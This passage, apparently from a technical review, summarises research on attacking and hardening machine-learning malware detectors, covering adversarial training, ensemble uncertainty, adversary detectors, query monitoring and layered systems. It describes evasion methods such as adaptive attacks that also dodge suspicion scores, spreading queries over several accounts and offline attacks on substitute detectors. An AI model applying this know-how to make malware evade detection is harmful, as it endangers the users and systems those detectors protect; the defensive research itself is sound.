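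A monotonic detector does not lose its protection in this way, because every retrained version is monotonic too. MalSets was also designed to cope with new features. Most Android detectors use a list of features fixed at training time, but in Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct feature strings from the test period had never appeared in the training year. MalSets uses a general text encoder that can convert any string into numbers, even one it has never seen.

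*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) describes hardening a Windows malware detector that adapts every month using 500 newly labelled programs. The detector converts each program into an image and learns features common to old and new samples. Li, Akil and Bertino trained it against two attacks, PGD, which here slightly changes every pixel of the image, and MalGuise, which alters a real program's control flow while preserving what the program does. The table gives averages over five monthly updates, with thresholds set for false positive rates of 0.5% to 2%.

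| Attack used in training | Evasion by PGD | Evasion by MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Training time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| PGD, small changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| PGD, large changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise, on new samples only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, on old and new samples | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

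The PGD attack in this table used the large changes. After the detector was trained on small changes, attacks that used small changes succeeded only 3.2% of the time, but the training gave little protection against larger ones. Training on one attack gave no useful protection against the other. For a vendor worried about MalGuise, altering only the new samples was clearly the better choice, because altering the old ones as well cut detection of ordinary malware by more than half and made training about 77 times slower than with no defence.

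PGD's 100% evasion rate matters less in practice because there may be no working program that produces the altered image. MalGuise modifies actual programs, so its results are closer to what a vendor would face. But MalGuise evaded the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time, while it evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time, so these tests give little evidence of how well the training would protect a weaker detector. Li, Akil and Bertino also counted only malware that all nine versions of their detector had caught before the attack. Less obvious malware would probably have evaded detection more often.

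They suggest training one model against each attack and flagging a file if either model does, as PEberus did. This would raise the false alarms of both models, and they have not yet tested it.

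## Tests of defences that flag suspicious files or queries

A detector can set a doubtful file aside for slower analysis instead of labelling it, or raise an alarm when someone seems to be testing the detector. These defences look for signs of manipulation, either in a single file or in the series of files that users submit. They are useful only if they flag few ordinary files and if attackers who know about them can't easily avoid them.

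### Disagreement within an ensemble

The designers of PDFrate, Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, proposed a way to find the files on which its answer is unreliable. PDFrate's score is the share *v* of its 1,000 decision trees that vote "malicious". Their measure of agreement among the trees is

*A* = 2 × |*v* − 0.5|

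If 80% of the trees vote "malicious", agreement is 60%. If 49% do, agreement is 2%, yet an ordinary cut-off of 50% would label that file benign, just like a file with no "malicious" votes. Smutz and Stavrou label a file "uncertain" if agreement is below 50%, which means that between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious".

The method works because the trees use different features. If the imitation is incomplete, the trees that rely on the imitated features vote "benign" while others still vote "malicious", so the file's score falls in the middle.

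The first test used 12,000 PDFs uploaded to VirusTotal over a year, half of them malicious. A version of PDFrate trained on more than 100,000 documents labelled 3.7% of the files uncertain. Setting these aside cut the share of malware passed as benign from 3.57% to 1.58% and the false positive rate from 0.22% to 0.08%. The ordinary cut-off would have labelled about two thirds of the uncertain files correctly, so most of the extra analysis would be unnecessary. An older version, trained on 10,000 documents, made far more mistakes and labelled 18.9% of the files uncertain. An operator could therefore treat a sudden rise in uncertain files as a sign that a detector is out of date, even if nobody has checked its labels.

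Smutz and Stavrou then repeated Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry attacks on the older version, with 100 altered files for each level of attacker knowledge. With the ordinary cut-off, 72 to 95 of each 100 files passed as benign. When the detector could also label files uncertain, 2 to 10 passed, except when the attacker knew the features, the training data and the type of classifier, in which case 33 did.

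The operator can widen or narrow the uncertain zone. The table shows the effect on the newer version, with the VirusTotal files in the middle columns and one set of 100 mimicry files in the last column.

| Agreement required | Files labelled uncertain | Malware passed as benign | Mimicry files passed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.57% | 84% |
| 20% | 0.92% | 3.03% | 31% |
| 30% | 1.88% | 2.13% | 12% |
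| 50% | 3.68% | 1.58% | 7% |
| 80% | 22.6% | 0.75% | 0% |

Most of the gain against mimicry comes from a fairly narrow zone of scores around 50%, where the altered files cluster. But these attackers did not know that a score of 45% would no longer be enough to avoid being flagged. They did submit the lowest-scoring of 30 candidates, but they chose it with their own copy of PDFrate. An attacker who could see the real scores could keep changing a file until it left the uncertain zone. For this reason, Smutz and Stavrou suggested that operators hide exact scores, though they acknowledged that a sufficiently faithful imitation would still succeed.

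A file can also be malicious even when the trees agree that it is benign. In a "reverse mimicry" attack, another research group had hidden malicious content inside benign PDFs instead of adding benign content to malicious ones. When the hidden content was a complete, compressed malicious PDF, 81 of 100 files passed as benign even on the newer version. The features did not cover the compressed content, so the trees agreed that these files were benign. Both versions easily recognised the hidden PDF once Smutz and Stavrou had extracted it.

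Smutz and Stavrou also tested whether the method could protect other kinds of model. A single support vector machine rated files altered by a gradient attack as only 9% likely to be malicious, on average. They replaced it with 100 such models, each trained on a random tenth of the features, and at most 8 of 100 attacked files then passed as benign. But the result depended heavily on the share of features. When each model used an eighth, at least 95 of 100 attacked files passed. When each used a twentieth, the combined models labelled only 2 of 100 ordinary benign files as benign. They found the right share by testing against these same attacks, which a defender facing a new attack could not do.

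### A second model that looks for manipulation

An adversary detector works alongside the malware detector. In their PAD paper, Li and colleagues combine the results of the two models as follows.

| Malware detector's label | File looks normal | File looks manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Accept | Defer |
| Malicious | Reject | Reject |

The adversary detector gives each file a suspicion score ψ(*x*), and a file looks manipulated if its score exceeds a threshold τ. In the tests, τ was set so that 5% of the files in a separate validation set scored above it. Deferred files need further analysis. If none is available, the system can treat them as malicious, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call conservative mode.

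PAD-SMA's adversary detector is an input-convex neural network. Its suspicion score is bowl-shaped, meaning that on a straight line between two inputs it never rises above the line that joins the scores at the two ends. Li and colleagues chose this shape to make adversarial training more reliable. An attacker who knows about both models wants the malware detector's error *F* to be large and the suspicion score to be small, and so looks for the altered vector *x*′ that maximises

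*J*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*′) − λψ(*x*′)

where λ sets how much avoiding suspicion matters. For a neural network, *F* is like a landscape with many peaks, and a gradient search may stop at a minor one. Subtracting a steep enough bowl leaves a dome with a single peak. For example, if *F* never curves upwards at a rate above 2, and ψ always curves upwards at a rate of at least 1, then λ = 3 makes *J* curve downwards everywhere. The search during training should then approach the worst possible attack, and a model that withstands that attack should withstand weaker ones too.

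Li and colleagues proved that after *T* steps, the share of the distance to the worst case that remains is at most

exp(−*rT*/*d*)

where *d* is the number of features and *r* is a constant no greater than 1. This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, it promises only that the search has covered up to 1% of the distance. It also requires a large λ, and an attacker is free to choose a small one.

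To train PAD-SMA, Li and colleagues first trained the adversary detector on ordinary vectors and on copies with at least half of the entries, picked at random, set to their highest value. They then trained both models on attacked vectors. At each step, the simulated attack tried three versions of projected gradient descent and kept the result that raised *J* most. They call this a stepwise mixture of attacks (SMA).

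They tested PAD-SMA on two collections of Android apps and reported that it lowered accuracy on unaltered apps by at most 2.16 percentage points. On the collection where most apps were benign, accuracy fell by only 1.55 points, but the share of benign apps that the malware detector wrongly flagged rose by more, from 0.45% to 2.36%. Retraining PAD-SMA with more weight on attacked examples raised its accuracy against the strongest mimicry attack on that collection from 74% to 85%, but lowered its F1 score on unaltered apps from 90 to 78.

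Li and colleagues also altered several thousand real apps and compared PAD-SMA with commercial scanners. PAD-SMA did better than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo, about as well as Microsoft, and worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. The comparison favoured the scanners in one respect, because the attacks used PAD-SMA's feature list but no information about the scanners' features.

### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

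In 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used two forms of their σ-binary attack against PAD-SMA and four other systems that have adversary detectors. The oblivious form took only the malware detector into account, while the adaptive form also had to keep the suspicion score below the threshold. The table shows the success rates in conservative mode.

| Defence | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack, up to 10 changes | Adaptive attack, no limit | Benign apps wrongly flagged, no attack |
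|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE (compares a file's activity inside the network with that of normal files) | 91.75% | 93.07% | 100% | 5.53% |
| DLA (a second network that examines activity in every layer) | 94.17% | 91.20% | 100% | 4.28% |
| DNN⁺ (an extra "manipulated" label) | 61.37% | 97.45% | 100% | 6.22% |
| ICNN (the convex detector without adversarial training) | 97.91% | 94.75% | 100% | 10.63% |
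| PAD-SMA | 3.32% | 36.34% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

Every oblivious attack fooled PAD-SMA's malware detector, but its adversary detector flagged 96.68% of them, so only 3.32% succeeded. This protection therefore depended on the attacker not taking the adversary detector into account. Adversarial training seems to matter more than the convex shape, since the convex detector without this training stopped almost nothing.

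The adversary detector still forced the attacker to make more changes. The median successful attack needed 13 changes when it had to evade both models, compared with 2 when it ignored the adversary detector. How much this helps depends on how hard the extra changes are to make in a working app, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not test.

The false positive rate is 10.43%, compared with 3.13% for the undefended network. At the higher rate, a phone with 41 apps, the 2012 average, would have about four false alarms. Deferring suspicious apps instead lowers the rate only to 7.86% and leaves 4.56% of apps without a label, so most of the false alarms come from the hardened malware detector itself.

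Li and colleagues ran 18 adaptive attacks and tried a range of values for λ. On the collection that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later used, however, six of the attacks left PAD-SMA's detection rate at exactly 99.65%, the same as with no attack. When an attack with full knowledge of a model doesn't change a single result, the problem probably lies in the attack itself. Li and colleagues took such results as support for their theory that extra steps should not help an attacker.

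The later test used many more steps and tuned the attack to each defence. It also set separate targets for the two models. Once a vector had evaded the malware detector by a safe margin, evading it by more did not improve the attack's objective, so further progress had to come from the suspicion score. In Li and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, a large gain against one model could make up for failure against the other.

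### Watching the queries

Query monitoring looks for an attack in progress by recording the files that remote users submit to a labelling service. An attacker who changes a file step by step and checks the label each time submits a long run of nearly identical files, which few ordinary users would do.

A simple monitor represents each submission as a feature vector, finds the most similar vectors from earlier submissions, and raises an alarm if their average distance from the new one is below a threshold. If unrelated apps typically differ in 80 features and the threshold is 20, a series of versions that differ from one another in five features would set off the alarm. A developer who submits successive builds of the same program might also set it off.

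*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) reviews the weaknesses of earlier query monitors, which researchers had not tested on malware. Some keep a separate history for each account, so an attacker can evade them by spreading queries over several accounts. Others compare submissions from all users but miss queries that an attacker has made dissimilar. A third kind looks for inputs unlike the training data, but an attacker may be able to keep queries within the normal range. Mimicry may help with this, because it makes a file more like ordinary software.

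Rashid and Such also argue that similarity between queries is a poorer clue for malware than for images. Attacks on malware detectors often transplant groups of features from benign programs, so one query can differ a lot from the next. Their monitor, MalProtect, therefore combines several indicators, including the distance between queries and the number of features they share. Another indicator uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal inputs and so rebuilds unusual ones badly. Each indicator gives a score from 0 to 1, and a final model predicts from these scores whether an attack is under way. MalProtect keeps one query history for all users and drops the oldest entries when it is full.

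In Rashid and Such's tests on Android and Windows malware, MalProtect cut the evasion rate of query attacks by more than 80% and outperformed the earlier monitors. They also report that an attacker with complete knowledge of MalProtect could not achieve significant evasion. They ran this adaptive test on their own defence, as Li and colleagues did for PAD-SMA, so an independent attack would be stronger evidence. The attacker in these experiments could submit feature vectors directly, whereas a real service would receive files.

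A monitor also needs enough queries to detect an attack. It would probably detect a search as long as Dang and colleagues', but EvadeDroid sends only a handful of queries per app, which leaves very little to compare.

### The cost of a flagged query

Even a service without a monitor can react when it flags a submission, for example by suspending the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should therefore measure the cost of an attack as

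cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged

where *Q*_total is the number of queries, *Q*_flagged is the number that the detector labels as bad, and *c*_flagged is much larger than the basic cost *c*₀. They tested attacks on image classifiers, not malware detectors, and found that existing label-only attacks had at least half of their queries flagged. They then redesigned the attacks to exchange flagged queries for unflagged ones, which cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

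Some of the redesigned attacks needed hundreds of times as many queries in total to reduce the number flagged, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. The most practical version did much better against a commercial detector of sexual images. It made 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the original made 225, of which 172 were flagged. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

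The figures may not apply to malware, but the cost formula does. In a search such as EvadeDroid's, which starts from recognised malware and stops when a version passes, the detector flags every query except the last. Each flagged query may also give the vendor a copy of the altered file, which it can use to write a signature or retrain its model. Reports that count only total queries leave this out.

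An attacker can avoid having queries flagged by developing the attack offline against a substitute detector. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks make no queries to the target but succeed less often, because the attacker has not tuned them to the target. Query monitoring therefore cannot detect them until the attacker uses the finished file. If the attacker trains the substitute on the target's own answers, they must submit many samples to the target, which will flag some of them.

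Services can also return a label without a score, which is easy to do but barely hindered the EvadeDroid attack. Another proposed defence returns inconsistent labels, but only for queries unlike the training data. Most honest users therefore avoid the errors that Lowd and Meek expected noisy answers to cause in spam filters, but the defence fails if the attacker's queries resemble the training data.

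### Layers of detection

Deferring a file helps only if a later analysis is better at judging it. Commercial products are thought to work in layers, starting with the checks that need the least computation, but vendors keep the details secret. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open layered system and compared 37 versions of it.

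The first layer checks files against signatures and a list of known benign files. A static model made of decision trees then scores the remaining files, using the same kind of features as the EMBER detector. The last layer runs the program in an emulator, a simulated Windows computer, and a neural network analyses the report of its behaviour. Extracting the static features takes about a quarter of a second per file, and emulation takes about eight seconds.

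In the standard version, the emulator runs every file that the earlier layers have neither recognised nor labelled malicious, including nearly all benign software. The other versions run a file only if the static model is unsure. They accept a file if its estimated probability of being malicious is at most a cut-off δ, reject it if the probability is at least 1 − δ, and emulate the rest. If an attacker adds benign material to a malicious file until the static model gives it a probability of 3%, the system accepts the file without running it at the largest δ in the study, 3.7%, but still emulates it at a medium δ of 0.3%.

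Some versions also used this filter during training, so each model learned only from the files that would reach it. This cut the number of behaviour reports for the last layer from 67,611 to as few as 3,373. The table compares four of the versions, all with a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Version | Training | Speed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Over 100 hours | At least 4 seconds per file | Strongest overall |
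| Medium δ, models trained on all data | Over 100 hours | About ten times faster | Close to the strongest |
| Medium δ, models trained on filtered data | Much shorter | About ten times faster | Detection on average less than 10% below the strongest |
| Largest δ, models trained on filtered data | Shortest | Among the fastest | Weak, because evading the static model is often enough |

The last version still caught about 96% of unaltered malware, so a vendor who tested only accuracy and speed could reasonably choose it. Its weakness appeared only when Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious programs by adding material, some of it copied from benign software. They counted a program as evasive if any one of several attacks got it past the detector.

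Signatures stopped about 75% of these attacks on the standard version when the attacker knew nothing about them, and about 25% when the attacker knew them and avoided material that matched. Much of the first layer's strength therefore depended on keeping the signatures secret, which is hard when a product stores them on customers' computers.

The emulation layer was the least accurate part of the system. It helped against attacks only when its model was trained on the full set of reports, and the version trained on the fewest reports stopped almost none of the files that reached it. Attacks also slowed the system, because the altered files were larger and more of them went to the emulator.

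Ponte and colleagues expect their figures to overstate robustness. They developed the attacks against the early layers, or against substitutes for them, and then tested the finished files on the whole system. None of the attacks was designed to disguise a program's behaviour while it ran, and none used the whole system's results to improve a file, because waiting for the emulator after each query would have taken too long. They also left out files that the emulator could not process, which a real product would still have to accept or reject.
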